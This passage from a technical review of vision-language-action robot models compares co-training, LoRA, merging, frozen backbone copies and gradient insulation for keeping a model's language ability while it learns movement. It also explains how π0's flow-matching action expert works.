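| Recoveries from errors | 8 of 10 | 8 of 14 | 7 of 12 |
| Interactions with a person | 20 of 20 | Not tested | 13 of 20 |

OneTwoVLA succeeded in 20 out of 20 interactions, each of which required it to switch to text, write something suitable and then move accordingly. This suggests that it seldom missed a cue from a person, though a new remark in the instruction is a strong cue, and the training demonstrations included annotated interactions. A version co-trained on 16,000 synthetic images with text succeeded 72.5% of the time on interactions absent from the robot data.

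The comparison with the separate planner does not isolate the effect of the learned switch either, because the planner was a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers called at fixed intervals. It was slow, sometimes gave the policy impossible steps, and often lost the context of a conversation. In one case the robot picked up the lemon vodka a person had asked for but did not continue making the cocktail. A fairer test of the learned switch would run OneTwoVLA's own network on a fixed schedule.

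### Later designs

The pair of decision tokens reappears in a successor, *AtomicVLA* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which predicts whether to think or act. Its text ends in a label for a basic skill, such as "pick" or "turn", and the label selects a set of weights specialised in that skill to help produce the movement. On three long tasks with a real arm, the version built on π0.5, a successor to π0, succeeded in 63.3% of trials, compared with 45% for π0.5. At least part of the benefit probably comes from the specialised weights, because in simulation, selecting them by skill gave 95.2% success, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary method that selects weights separately for each token. Zhang and colleagues do not report how accurately the model chooses between thinking and acting.

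Other researchers have moved the choice out of the policy. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) uses a separate estimate of the task's complexity to decide whether extra reasoning is needed. This requires no change to the underlying model, whereas OneTwoVLA can switch because that particular model was trained on specially prepared data. In *VLA-Thinker* (2026), a "controller (or parser)" decides whether the model continues reasoning or outputs a movement. The two terms differ in meaning, because a parser that recognises the start of a movement in the model's output only carries out the network's choice, while a controller with its own rule makes the choice itself.

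According to *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), most vision-language-action models that reason always generate their reasoning before their movement, so they don't decide whether to speak or move.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they selected the moments for reasoning by hand. They expect better timing to require reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different choices and training strengthens those that lead to good results. *Switch-Reasoner* (2026) applies this method to models that answer questions about images and text. The model either answers directly or calls a "thinking tool", so each choice is explicit and training can reward it. For a robot, the reward would also have to include a penalty for standing still for two or three seconds.

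## What joint training on words and movements gains and loses

A network can choose between a word and a movement only if it can still produce both after training. RT-2's designers also expected joint training to make the robot better by letting the network apply knowledge from the web, and it did. But later researchers found that robot training can leave a vision-language model unable to answer a yes-or-no question about a photograph. How serious this loss is depends on whether the network has lost its knowledge or only the ability to put it into words.

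### What RT-2 gained from the web

In about 6,000 trials, Brohan and colleagues compared RT-2 with other policies trained on the same robot recordings. One was RT-1, which has 35 million parameters and contains no vision-language model.

| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 from PaLI-X, 55 billion | RT-2 from PaLM-E, 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 92% | 91% | 93% |
| Unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings | 32% | 62% | 62% |
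| Understanding symbols | 16% | 82% | 36% |
| Reasoning | 16% | 46% | 43% |
| Recognising people | 20% | 53% | 43% |

Web knowledge made no difference on familiar tasks, but it roughly doubled the success rate in unfamiliar conditions. The tasks in the last three rows required knowledge that the robot recordings did not contain. For example, the robot had to push a can onto a picture of a heart, move a banana near the sum of two plus one, or follow an instruction in German. The PaLI-X version averaged a 60% success rate across these three rows, and RT-1 averaged 17%.

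The two versions of RT-2 had different strengths. The PaLM-E version did better on arithmetic, 35% against 25%, despite being much smaller, which Brohan and colleagues attribute to PaLM-E's original training data. Those data also included robot images, without movements, that resembled some of the scenes in the test on unfamiliar scenes, so parts of that test may have been less new to the PaLM-E version.

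RT-2 did not learn new motions from web data. It did poorly at wiping with a towel, folding one, or grasping an object by its handle. In a tabletop experiment, it correctly moved to a pen and pushed it, but the pen rolled off the table. The model had learned to push blocks, and being able to recognise a pen did not help it predict how the pen would roll.

RT-1 and RT-2 differ in size as well as in web knowledge. To separate the two, Brohan and colleagues trained versions of the PaLI-X model in different ways and tested them in unfamiliar conditions:

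| Training | 5 billion parameters | 55 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 9% | Not tested |
| Web data first, then robot data only | 42% | 52% |
| Web data first, then robot and web data together | 44% | 62% |

(For the last figure the paper prints 62 in one table and 63 in another. The six scores behind it average 62.3.)

Size alone did not help, since the network with 5 billion parameters did worse than the tiny RT-1 when trained from scratch. Pretraining on web data added 33 points. Joint training, which keeps web data in the mix during robot training, added only 2 more points at this size and 10 at the larger one.

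The 2-point average combines large gains and losses. Co-training raised the smaller model's success rate with the easier unfamiliar objects from 24% to 60%, but lowered it from 79% to 67% on the easier unfamiliar backgrounds and from 50% to 29% on the harder ones. The larger model improved in five of the six categories and stayed level in the other. Brohan and colleagues say co-training helps because the original data keep the network from forgetting concepts it learned earlier. They report no question-answering scores for RT-2 after robot training, so their results do not test this explanation directly.

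### A larger collection of robot data

OpenVLA relied more on robot data. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 970,000 robot demonstrations and left web data out of this stage. Across 29 tasks, the model's success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher than that of RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2 trained on recordings from several kinds of robot.

This does not show that co-training is unnecessary, because the models differed in too many other ways. RT-2-X learned from about 350,000 demonstrations. OpenVLA's developers also cleaned their data more carefully and used a different backbone with different image encoders. RT-2-X did better than OpenVLA on tasks that depended on concepts from the web, as one would expect of a larger, co-trained model. A controlled test would train OpenVLA twice on the same demonstrations, once with web data and once without.

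### What happens to the answers

In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave OpenVLA twelve standard tests of image understanding, and it scored zero on ten. The vision-language model OpenVLA was built from had scored 42.5% on TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs.

The loss also occurs in models that produce movements through a separate module. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), Yu, Lian and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, on robot data alone. Its score on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in an image, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. In *From Pixels to Actions* (2026), Fan, Diao and colleagues report that their model, NEO-VLA, could no longer produce valid text after training on movements alone, and they give no scores for it.

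Half of POPE's questions have the answer "yes", so a model that guessed would score about 50%. A model that answered every question "yes" or "no" could score 0.04%, or one correct answer in 2,500, only if it knew the correct answers and gave the opposite. It is far more likely that the model stopped giving usable answers.

Yu and colleagues do not state how they scored the replies, and the result depends heavily on the method. Gibberish would score zero if the scoring program accepted only the exact word "yes" or "no", but 50% if it counted every reply without a "no" as a "yes". If the figure is an F1 score, which measures how well a model finds the "yes" cases, a model that always said "no" would also score zero.

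OpenVLA also had puzzling results on MMBench, a multiple-choice test with the same questions in English and Chinese. It scored zero in English but 43.0% in Chinese, where its original model had scored 55.7%. Unless the 43.0% is an error or a product of the scoring program, OpenVLA still had much of the knowledge that the English test was supposed to measure.

The way these models are trained helps explain the failure. In OpenVLA's robot data, every correct answer consists of action tokens, and no example penalises the network for producing them after an ordinary question. When a model has a separate movement module, training on movements alone never penalises wrong words. This training changes the backbone's internal vectors to suit the module, and the layer that turns those vectors into words may no longer fit them.

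Writing some text during training is not enough to prevent this. Hancock and colleagues also tested ECoT, a variant of OpenVLA that writes out its reasoning before each movement, and it too scored at or near zero on most of the twelve tests. Its training text was all about robot tasks, so the model had practised only one narrow kind of writing.

Researchers reported in March 2026 that pretrained vision-language-action models are surprisingly resistant to losing earlier robot skills while learning new ones. The models can still lose the ability to answer questions, because a new robot task uses the same form of output as earlier tasks, and often similar motions, while conversation requires a form of output that robot data don't include.

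### Whether the knowledge is gone

"ChatVLA" (2025), which presents a model that both converses and controls a robot, uses the term "spurious forgetting" for a loss of knowledge that is only apparent. In this account, robot training disrupts the connection between what the network sees and the words for it, but much of the knowledge remains. If so, a little training on text should restore the answers much faster than the model could learn them from scratch.

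In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) restored the answers without retraining either model. They started from PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, and two robot models built from it: π0.5, which produces continuous movements, and π0-FAST, which writes them as tokens.

For each matrix of weights W, they first computed the change that robot training had made:

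Δ = W(robot) − W(original)

They then split Δ into components, ordered from the strongest to the weakest. Each consists of a strength σ and two vectors u and v. Finally, they added the components back to the original weights, each multiplied by its own coefficient α between 0 and 1:

W(merged) = W(original) + Σₖ αₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

The merged model is identical to the original model when every α is 0 and to the robot model when every α is 1. Training adjusted only these coefficients, which number about 380,000, so that the merged model would describe images as PaliGemma did and move as the robot model did. This took about three hours on one graphics card.

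| Model | VQAv2, questions about photographs | Robot success on LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 8.2% | 91.3% |
| π0.5 merged with PaliGemma | 48.7% | 90.2% |
| π0-FAST | 9.9% | 80.0% |
| π0-FAST merged with PaliGemma | 28.9% | 71.4% |

(The robot figures are averages over three groups of simulated tasks.)

Simply averaging the weights of π0-FAST and PaliGemma did not work. A model halfway between the two answered 21.7% of the questions correctly and completed none of the robot tasks. The merged model has to keep some of the differences between their weights and drop others within the same matrix.

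Merging restores some of PaliGemma's original weights, and the knowledge may have come back with them, so this recovery doesn't show that π0.5 still had that knowledge. The experiment does show that one set of weights can both answer questions and control the simulated robot. For π0.5, the coefficients of the 200 strongest components averaged zero, yet the robot still succeeded. Some of the large changes that robot training made to the network were therefore unnecessary for these tasks.

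π0-FAST recovered less of its language and also lost some of its robot skill. Aissi and colleagues suspect that this is because words and movements share one output there. That would be a real disadvantage of RT-2's design, but the comparison involves only two models, which also differ in their earlier training.

The text that π0.5 still produced before merging is the best hint that some knowledge survives. When asked to describe an image, the model sometimes repeated "Wood" over and over, and sometimes wrote a fragment that fitted the scene, such as "Kitchen pan". In those cases it had apparently recognised something but could not form a sentence about it.

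A more direct test would leave the robot-trained network unchanged and train a small classifier to answer POPE's questions from its internal vectors. If the classifier did as well as one trained on the original model, the network would still have the information and would have lost only the ability to put it into words. If it did no better than guessing, that would suggest the information was gone, or at least harder to extract. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Aissi and colleagues report such a test.

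### Comparing the remedies

Researchers have tried to preserve the model's language ability by continuing to train it on language, changing fewer weights, keeping a second copy of the network, and merging models. In the table, the first pair of numbers compares the original vision-language model with the finished robot model, and the second compares robot success without and with the method.

| Remedy | Answers to questions | Robot success |
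|---|---|---|
| Co-training (Fan and colleagues) | TextVQA: 76.6% → 76.4% | Simulated tasks in altered scenes: 10.7% → 69.4% |
| Light training, with movements in words (Hancock and colleagues) | TextVQA: 68.9% → 64.9% | Finding an object beside a cartoon character: 30% → 60% |
| Frozen second copy (Yu and colleagues) | Cannot change in the frozen copy | SimplerEnv, a simulator: 55.2% → 64.5% |
| Merging (Aissi and colleagues) | VQAv2: 53.8% → 48.7% | LIBERO: 91.3% → 90.2% |

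The teams used different backbones and tests, so the rows do not form a ranking. In the second row, both versions had the same light training, so the robot comparison measures only the effect of using words.

### Why results on co-training disagree

Yu and colleagues trained on equal parts robot data and general questions about images, and still saw a steep decline on four tests of understanding. They conclude that co-training reduces the decline without fixing its cause. Fan and colleagues found almost no decline across five tests. The largest drop was 1.5 points, and one score rose.

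Hancock and colleagues tested two other co-trained models, with mixed results. On TextVQA, MolmoAct scored 57.5% and π0.5 only 10.0%. But MolmoAct scored 2.0% on AI2D, a multiple-choice test about diagrams. Guessing would do much better, so MolmoAct may have had trouble with the answer format.

The amount of text does not seem to explain the disagreement. Fan and colleagues added text only at every other training step and multiplied its penalty by 0.1, which seems to give text less weight than an equal mix would. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the backbone, and their peak rate was five times the one Yu and colleagues give for their main experiments, so they did not protect the backbone by changing it more slowly.

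The order of training is a more likely cause. A new movement module starts with random weights, so its first errors provide little information about how the backbone should change, and they can damage the backbone if they reach it. Hancock and colleagues point to this risk. Fan and colleagues avoided it by keeping the backbone fixed for the first 113,400 steps while the module learned to use it. They then trained the whole network and added text. Yu and colleagues describe no such stage in their co-training. Another technique prevents the module's errors from ever reaching the backbone.

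Two other differences may matter. Fan and colleagues had trained their own backbone, so they could choose text similar to what it had learned, while Yu and colleagues started from a finished model. Fan and colleagues also averaged each adjustment over 8,192 examples, compared with 256 in Yu and colleagues' main experiments. Repeating the equal mix with a frozen first stage would show how much the order matters, but neither team tried this.

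The rise in robot success from 10.7% to 69.4% is also hard to interpret. Both figures come from RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated two-arm tasks, and are for policies trained in clean scenes and tested in randomised ones. Fan and colleagues take the result as evidence that understanding and robust movement depend on each other.

However, they do not report how the model without co-training did in clean scenes. If it failed there too, the difference would reflect poor control in general rather than trouble with unfamiliar scenes. Other policies also drop sharply when the scene changes. FastWAM fell from 77.8% to 1.9%, and π0.5 from 70.7% to 46.0%. The co-trained NEO-VLA fell only from 75.8% to 69.4%, but the text data may have helped by exposing the network to more varied images rather than by preserving its ability to answer questions.

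### Changing fewer weights

Hancock and colleagues avoided co-training. Their model, VLM2VLA, starts from Gemma 3, a vision-language model with 12 billion parameters, and learns through low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method leaves each original matrix W fixed and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A:

W' = W + BA

For example, if W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 128,000 weights, or 0.8% as many. Training changes only B and A, so it can alter the network's behaviour in far fewer ways than training W directly could.

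Hancock and colleagues thought that such light training would work only if the robot data resembled the model's earlier training data, so they had Gemini rewrite the recordings in words. VLM2VLA first names the next subtask, then describes a rough direction such as "move left", then writes the distances as ordinary numbers. Before any robot training, Gemma gave these descriptions a much higher probability than movements written with rarely used tokens.

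VLM2VLA kept more than 85% of its original performance on the question-answering tests. To see whether describing movements in words was responsible, Hancock and colleagues trained a second version in the same way but replaced the digits in the movements with ten rarely used tokens. This version retained about as much overall, though it did slightly better than VLM2VLA on MMMU, a test of college-level questions, and worse on questions about charts. Most of the retained performance was therefore due to LoRA rather than to the wording of the movements.

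The wording did affect robot control. In one task, the robot had to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a Pokémon cartoon character who does not appear in the robot data. VLM2VLA succeeded in 60% of 30 trials, compared with 30% for the version with rare tokens. Both had kept their ability to answer questions, so keeping knowledge does not guarantee that the robot can use it. The trials were few, but VLM2VLA also did better on the other four tasks.

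OpenVLA, which had learned from many more demonstrations, did best on the two simplest tasks, picking up a carrot and putting it on a plate. When the instruction was to put an eggplant in a pan and then lift a fish, it often completed the first part and never attempted the second. It also did much worse than VLM2VLA with instructions in Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi. OpenVLA's backbone was smaller and may have been worse than Gemma at these languages even before robot training, so robot training may not be the cause.

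This approach limits VLM2VLA's speed and dexterity. It takes a median of 6.1 seconds to generate each group of movements, and it can shift the hand but not rotate it. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checks whether each subtask is complete.

More complex movements might also need larger changes than LoRA allows. When Aissi and colleagues kept only the strongest components of the change in π0.5's weights, they needed at least 1,024 per matrix for the robot to succeed more than 90% of the time, and it never succeeded with 16 or fewer. This is only weak evidence, because a network trained under a tight limit from the start can find a different solution from one cut down after training.

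### Keeping a second copy

As a remedy, Yu and colleagues run two copies of the same vision-language model. One stays frozen while the other learns from robot data and, at each layer, can also read the frozen copy's internal states. A movement module then reads from the trained copy.

Because the copy that answers is frozen, robot training cannot change its answers. In terms of the five levels of sharing, speaking and acting now have separate weights and separate training signals, but the robot can still use the speaking network's knowledge.

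Yu and colleagues raised robot success from 55.2% to 64.5% by using two copies of the backbone and freezing one. The gain does not come mainly from size, because a single model with 8 billion parameters, about as many as the two copies together, reached only 56.3%. When both copies were trained, success was 58.8%, so freezing accounts for more than half of the improvement. With an older backbone, Qwen2.5-VL, the second copy helped only when it was frozen.

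On a real arm, the gains were at least as large, though each was measured in only 30 trials. The two-copy model placed a block of an unfamiliar colour in a box in 15 of 30 trials, compared with 9 for the ordinary model. When asked to put away all the blocks, it succeeded in 3 trials and the ordinary model in none.

### Instructions that make no difference

A robot's success rate can improve for reasons other than better-preserved language. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a different problem, in which the robot ignores its instruction. On 24 simulated household tasks, a policy trained without any instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for an ordinary policy.

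This is possible because many robot recordings show only one task in each scene. If the instruction is always "open the cabinet" whenever a cabinet is in view, the network can learn the movement from the image alone. On one group of LIBERO tasks, where the same objects appear with several different instructions, the policy without instructions fell to 9.8%, while the ordinary policy reached 97.4%.

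Lian and colleagues express the limit as

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Here H is the uncertainty about the instruction ℓ once the image v is known, and I is how much also knowing the movement a would reduce that uncertainty. If a scene allows four equally likely instructions, H is 2 bits. If it allows only one, H is zero, and the network cannot learn from the recordings that words affect movement.

LangForce counters this during training by adding 64 special tokens whose internal states are the only information the movement module receives. In one pass through the network, these tokens come before the instruction and can reflect only the image, while in another they come after it and can reflect both. Training rewards the network when the tokens make the instruction easier to predict than the image alone does. The network could also earn this reward by becoming worse at predicting the instruction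 from the image, which would damage its language ability, so training does not update the weights based on that part of the comparison.

On SimplerEnv, LangForce raised success from 55.2% to 66.5%, while the frozen copy raised the same baseline to 64.5%. LangForce uses only one network and improves success by making movements depend more on the instruction. The frozen copy may help partly in the same way, since it gives the trained copy a reliable representation of the instruction.

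A network has to understand words to follow an instruction, but it also has to produce them to answer a question. A robot could therefore get better at following instructions while remaining unable to explain what it is doing, and success rates on robot tasks would not show this.

### Whether larger models forget less

The clearest evidence that larger models keep more of their language ability comes from PaLM-E. Driess and colleagues found that after training on images and robot plans, the version with 12 billion parameters had lost 87.3% of the language-generation performance of the model it started from, while the version with 562 billion had lost 3.9%. PaLM-E still produced only text, and learning to produce movements may disrupt language ability more.

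The evidence from RT-2 is weaker. Co-training helped the 55-billion-parameter model more than the 5-billion-parameter one, perhaps because the larger model had more knowledge worth keeping. But Brohan and colleagues co-trained the larger model for only 80,000 steps, compared with 270,000 for the smaller one, so the larger model had less opportunity to forget.

Larger backbones do not always produce better robot policies. In Yu and colleagues' single-network tests, Qwen3-VL did about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 4 billion. With Qwen2.5-VL, the success rate fell from 52.5% to 44.8% when the backbone grew from 3 to 7 billion parameters. These results concern movement, not language.

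To measure how size affects forgetting, researchers would have to train one design at several sizes on the same robot data and test its answers before and after. Aissi and colleagues leave this question open because they worked only with models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. NEO-VLA's backbone has 2 billion, OpenVLA has 7 billion and VLM2VLA has 12 billion, so none of these models is larger than the version of PaLM-E that lost most of its language ability.

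## Why later models gave movement its own module

Training on words and movements together can preserve a model's language ability, but generating movements token by token is still slow. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) removed movements from the model's vocabulary and generated them in a separate module. Most later designs have kept such a module, but their developers disagree about how closely to connect it to the part that handles language.

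### How π0 produces a movement

π0 starts from PaliGemma, which has 3 billion parameters, and adds an untrained action expert with 300 million. The model receives two or three camera images, an instruction and the angles of the robot's joints, and it produces a chunk of 50 commands.

The backbone and the expert are connected only through attention, the operation that lets one position in a sequence draw on others. At each layer, every position produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The network compares a position's query with the keys of the positions it may draw on, then averages their values, giving more weight to better matches. The expert has one position for each of the 50 commands. These positions draw on one another and on the backbone's keys and values for the images and the instruction. The backbone does not use anything from the expert, so the program can run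 the backbone once per chunk and reuse its keys and values.

The expert learns by flow matching. For each recorded chunk A, the training program draws random noise ε of the same shape and a number τ between 0 and 1, and mixes the chunk with the noise:

A(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the operator's movement. From the mixture and the observation o, the expert predicts a velocity v, meaning how the mixture should change to become the movement. The penalty is the squared distance from the correct velocity:

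L = ‖v(A(τ), o) − (A − ε)‖²

Black and colleagues print the target as ε − A, but their rule for generating movements requires A − ε, which the *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* uses. Training draws low values of τ more often, so the expert is trained most on very noisy mixtures.

To move the robot, the program starts from pure noise and takes ten steps of size δ = 0.1:

A(τ + δ) = A(τ) + δ × v(A(τ), o)

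Each step adjusts all 50 commands at once, so a chunk takes one run of the backbone and ten runs of the much smaller expert, regardless of how many joints the robot has.

Here is an invented example in which a movement is a single number. A cup stands in the way, and operators passed it on the right (+1) in half of the recordings and on the left (−1) in the other half. A network that predicted one number under a squared penalty would learn the average, 0, and hit the cup. In flow matching, the starting noise determines the side. If A = +1, ε = −0.5 and τ = 0.4, the mixture is 0.1 and the correct velocity is 1.5. Some recordings with A = −1 produce the same mixture, so the best prediction is the average velocity over all the recordings that could have led to it. For a perfectly trained network that starts from a noise value of 0.5, the ten steps give:

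| τ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The value first drifts towards the middle, because both sides are still plausible at high noise, and then moves to the right of the cup. If it started at −0.5, it would end at −1. Action tokens can also represent two alternatives, by giving half the probability to each of two bins, so flow matching's ability to do this is an advantage over simple averaging but not over RT-2. Flow matching is faster than generating tokens and doesn't round values to bins.

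Of the five levels of sharing, π0 drops the shared vocabulary and weights. Black and colleagues found that separate weights for the robot's state and movements worked better than one set for everything. Every run ends in a movement, so the model no longer chooses between speaking and moving, and movements don't have to wait for text. The training signal is still shared, so errors in movement adjust the backbone.

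### Errors that reach the backbone

To reduce a penalty, a training program computes its gradient, which determines the direction and size of the change to each weight. In π0, the gradient passes from the expert through attention into the backbone. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that this slows training and makes the robot worse at following instructions. When told to clear away a spoon, a robot running π0 picked up a piece of trash.

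Like Hancock and colleagues, they suspect the expert's random starting weights. A toy network with two weights shows why these could do harm. The backbone supplies a number w, which starts at 1, the expert multiplies it by u, and the correct movement is 1. If u starts at 0.5, the output is 0.5, which is too low, so training raises w. If u starts at −0.5, the output is −0.5, which is also too low, but training now has to lower w to raise the output. The same recording therefore moves the backbone's weight in opposite directions, depending only on the expert's starting weight.

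The simplest protection is to freeze the backbone. Driess and colleagues tried this, and the robot's score was 0%. PaliGemma had not trained on robot data, and its internal states did not contain what the expert needed. (The frozen copy in Yu and colleagues' two-copy model could help because a second, trained copy stood between it and the movement module.)

Their remedy, knowledge insulation, trains the backbone on movements without using the expert's errors. The backbone learns to predict text and FAST tokens, the compressed action tokens, while the expert learns to produce the same movements as continuous numbers. The total penalty is

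L = −Σ log p(token) + α‖v − (A − ε)‖²

and a stop-gradient keeps the second term away from the backbone. In the toy network, this means that the program uses w as usual to compute the output but treats it as a constant when it works out the adjustments, so only u changes. In the real network, what a position in the expert receives from attention is

P(ab) × sg(V(b)) + P(aa) × V(a)

Here V(b) and V(a) are the values from the backbone and the expert, the two P terms are the attention weights, and sg marks the stop-gradient, which also applies to the backbone's keys. Since the two penalties now adjust separate sets of parameters, they don't need to be balanced, and α can be 1.

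Both parts train on the same movements, so the expert could copy the correct answer from the action tokens. The attention mask, which controls what information each position can use, prevents this. It lets the action tokens and the continuous movements draw on the images and the instruction, but not on each other.

### What insulation improves

Driess and colleagues retrained the competing designs on their own data. π0-FAST is the purely token-based model, with no expert.

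| | Insulated model | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps to reach similar performance at clearing a table | 1 × | 7.5 × | About 1 × |
| Chunks computed per second | About 10 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Score on real tasks with the DROID robot | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Success on long simulated tasks (LIBERO) | 85.8% | 85.2% | 60.2% |

The insulated model learned as quickly as the token-based one and ran as fast as π0. π0-FAST followed instructions well when clearing a table but took twice as long. The DROID scores are less decisive because each has a margin of error of 0.09 either way. On the long LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA-OFT reached 94.5%, well above all three. Producing both kinds of movement adds about 20% to the computation for each training step, but the faster learning saves more than that overall.

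The table does not isolate the stop-gradient's effect, because π0 also lacked action tokens and web data. A fairer comparison is with joint training, which uses the same data and both penalties but lets the expert's gradient into the backbone. In one task, the robot had to open a drawer in an unfamiliar kitchen, put objects into it and close it. The insulated model did better than the jointly trained one, which had trouble following the instructions. Physical Intelligence's *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025) gives a p-value of 0.049 for this difference, meaning that two equally good models would differ at least this much about 5% of the time. The p-value for folding shirts was 0.083. Each model had only ten trials per task, so these results are modest evidence for the stop-gradient.

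Web data can provide some of the same benefit. Jointly trained models followed instructions well in several tests if their training included ordinary images and text, and web data mattered more than the stop-gradient for moving unfamiliar objects into a drawer. Insulation helped most where web data was missing. Driess and colleagues acknowledge that their model still ignores some instructions, probably because the task can often be predicted from the scene alone in the recordings. LangForce addresses this problem.

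A variant without an expert supports this explanation. Its design is adapted from the image generator Transfusion. The backbone's own weights turn noise into movements, and only the small layers that convert movements into and out of the network are new. This variant followed instructions better than π0, so using the same weights for language and continuous movement does not necessarily damage instruction following. The expert's random starting weights are a more likely cause. The variant was slower than the insulated model, though, because every step from noise to movement ran through the large backbone.

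None of these tests measures how well the model still answers questions.

### Tokens that never move the robot

The insulated model uses action tokens only during training. The backbone learns to predict them, and words and movements still share one vocabulary. After training, Physical Intelligence discards the tokens and lets the expert move the robot. The company compares movement by tokens to controlling an arm by naming the muscles that should contract.

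Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoAct2 Action Reasoning Models for Real-World Deployment*, divide this process into stages. They first train the backbone on next-token prediction for 200,000 steps, with 90% of the examples from robots and 10% from images, video and text. They then add an expert with 36 layers, the same number as in the backbone, so that each expert layer can read the keys and values of the matching backbone layer. For another 100,000 steps, the backbone continues to train on next-token prediction alongside the expert, while a stop-gradient prevents the expert's errors from changing the backbone's weights. The expert trains on four copies of each recorded movement with different amounts of noise, and the backbone runs only once for all four.

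The stop-gradient is removed when the model is adapted to a particular robot, because keeping it brought no consistent benefit. This fits the idea that the danger comes from a new, randomly initialized expert, since by then the expert has trained for 100,000 steps. But the adaptation uses only robot data, so the model's answers may still get worse.

Liu and colleagues call the general method token co-training. In their version, the backbone processes the images and instruction once, the program ignores its predictions for action tokens, and the expert generates the movement. The choice of tokens still affects how well the robot moves, even though the robot never carries them out. With one backbone, three kinds of learned tokens gave average success rates of 58% to 59% on simulated tasks, while binning and FAST did worse. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the effect to the first token in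 their own encoding, which summarises the whole chunk. To predict it, the backbone has to work out the overall movement from the images and instruction alone, and the expert can then use the result.

The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report*, from the company X Square Robot, reports a larger effect on real robots. Replacing FAST with learned tokens raised average progress on four tasks from 29.3% to 48.1%, although the expert produced every movement in both cases. The learned tokens were also trained to match what the cameras show. A better set of action tokens therefore gives the expert better internal states to read, so the shared vocabulary helps with movement as well as protecting the language side.

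### A case where blocking the gradient did worst

The same report contains the strongest evidence against insulation. X Square Robot's engineers trained one design in four ways and tested each version on five real tasks after 70,000 training steps. All four versions started from the same vision-language model and an untrained expert, and all four trained partly on ordinary image-and-text data.

| Training | Backbone learns action tokens | Expert's errors reach the backbone | Average task progress |
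|---|---|---|---|
| Everything together | Yes | Yes | 57.0% |
| Insulated at first, then together | Yes | Later only | 49.6% |
| Without action tokens | No | Yes | 36.6% |
| Insulated throughout | Yes | No | 31.9% |

Blocking the gradient lowered performance by 25 points. The insulated expert also learned more slowly and ended with a higher penalty, so it apparently could not use a backbone well if the backbone did not adapt to it. Yet after the early part of training, the expert's errors accounted for only about 5% of the changes to the backbone. If both measurements are right, small changes to the backbone that suit the expert can matter a great deal for movement.

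The second row doesn't fit well with the explanation based on random weights. If the expert damaged the backbone at the start of training, insulating the backbone early and opening the connection later should have worked best, but it did worse than leaving the connection open throughout. However, that model spent fewer of its 70,000 steps with the connection open, so a longer run might have closed the gap.

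Insulation barely helped with language either. All four models scored about the same on questions about images, with the fully insulated one slightly ahead. The finished Wall-OSS-0.5, trained without insulation, lost 15 points on a general test of questions about real-world photographs, while its score for locating objects from a robot's viewpoint rose by 21.8 points. In pilot runs, the engineers traced a similar loss to the action tokens. These changed the backbone so much that the engineers added 12 million questions and answers about robot scenes to compensate. A stop-gradient does not protect the backbone from action tokens, which Physical Intelligence regards as the gentler signal.

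Each company's result may be right for its own model. The companies used different backbones, action tokens and penalties for the expert, and the Wall-OSS comparison was short. Both found that action tokens help even when another module moves the robot. Adding them raised progress from 36.6% to 57.0% in the Wall-OSS comparison, and Driess and colleagues found that even simple binning, used only for training, was better than continuous movements alone.

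*Igniting VLMs toward the Embodied Space* (2025) describes an intermediate method for training an earlier WALL-OSS model. Its developers first trained the backbone on action tokens, then froze it while training the new flow-matching module, and finally trained both together. Wall-OSS-0.5 replaced these stages with a single one. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to train one model with and without the stop-gradient for much longer than 70,000 steps, and measure both its movements and its answers during training.

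### Bringing the backbone back into movement

In π0 and the insulated models, the backbone finishes processing the scene and the instruction before the expert starts generating the movement. *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation*, from November 2026, introduces JADE, a model built on π0.5 whose backbone also processes the unfinished movement at every step.

1. An encoder compresses the current noisy chunk into eight short vectors.
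2. The backbone processes these vectors together with the images and the instruction, whose keys and values it has already computed.
3. The expert reads the result and predicts the velocity, the program takes a step, and the cycle repeats with the updated chunk.

The connection from the backbone's new output to the expert starts at zero strength, so JADE at first behaves exactly like π0.5 and gradually learns how much to use that output. The backbone is also trained to predict the vectors of the clean movement from those of the noisy one. JADE lets the expert's errors reach the backbone too, which is the opposite of insulation.

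The developers trained JADE and π0.5 on the same 100 demonstrations for each of four two-arm tasks. In 30 trials per task, JADE succeeded 70.0% of the time and π0.5 49.2%. On RoboTwin 2.0, the set of simulated two-arm tasks, JADE averaged 66.9% and π0.5 57.3%. On RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 harder tasks, JADE scored 12.67% and π0.5 6.91%.

Does the benefit come from seeing the movement, or just from the additional computation? When the developers replaced the eight movement vectors with eight learned vectors that carried no information about the current chunk, the RoboTwin average fell to 59.0%. They also took the trained JADE model and changed only how it ran on ten RoboDojo tasks:

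| What the backbone's added signal reflects | Success |
|---|---|
| The current movement at every step | 15.0% |
| The movement one step earlier | 14.3% |
| The initial noise, with an updated τ | 12.1% |
| The initial noise, computed once | 11.9% |
| No added signal | 11.1% |

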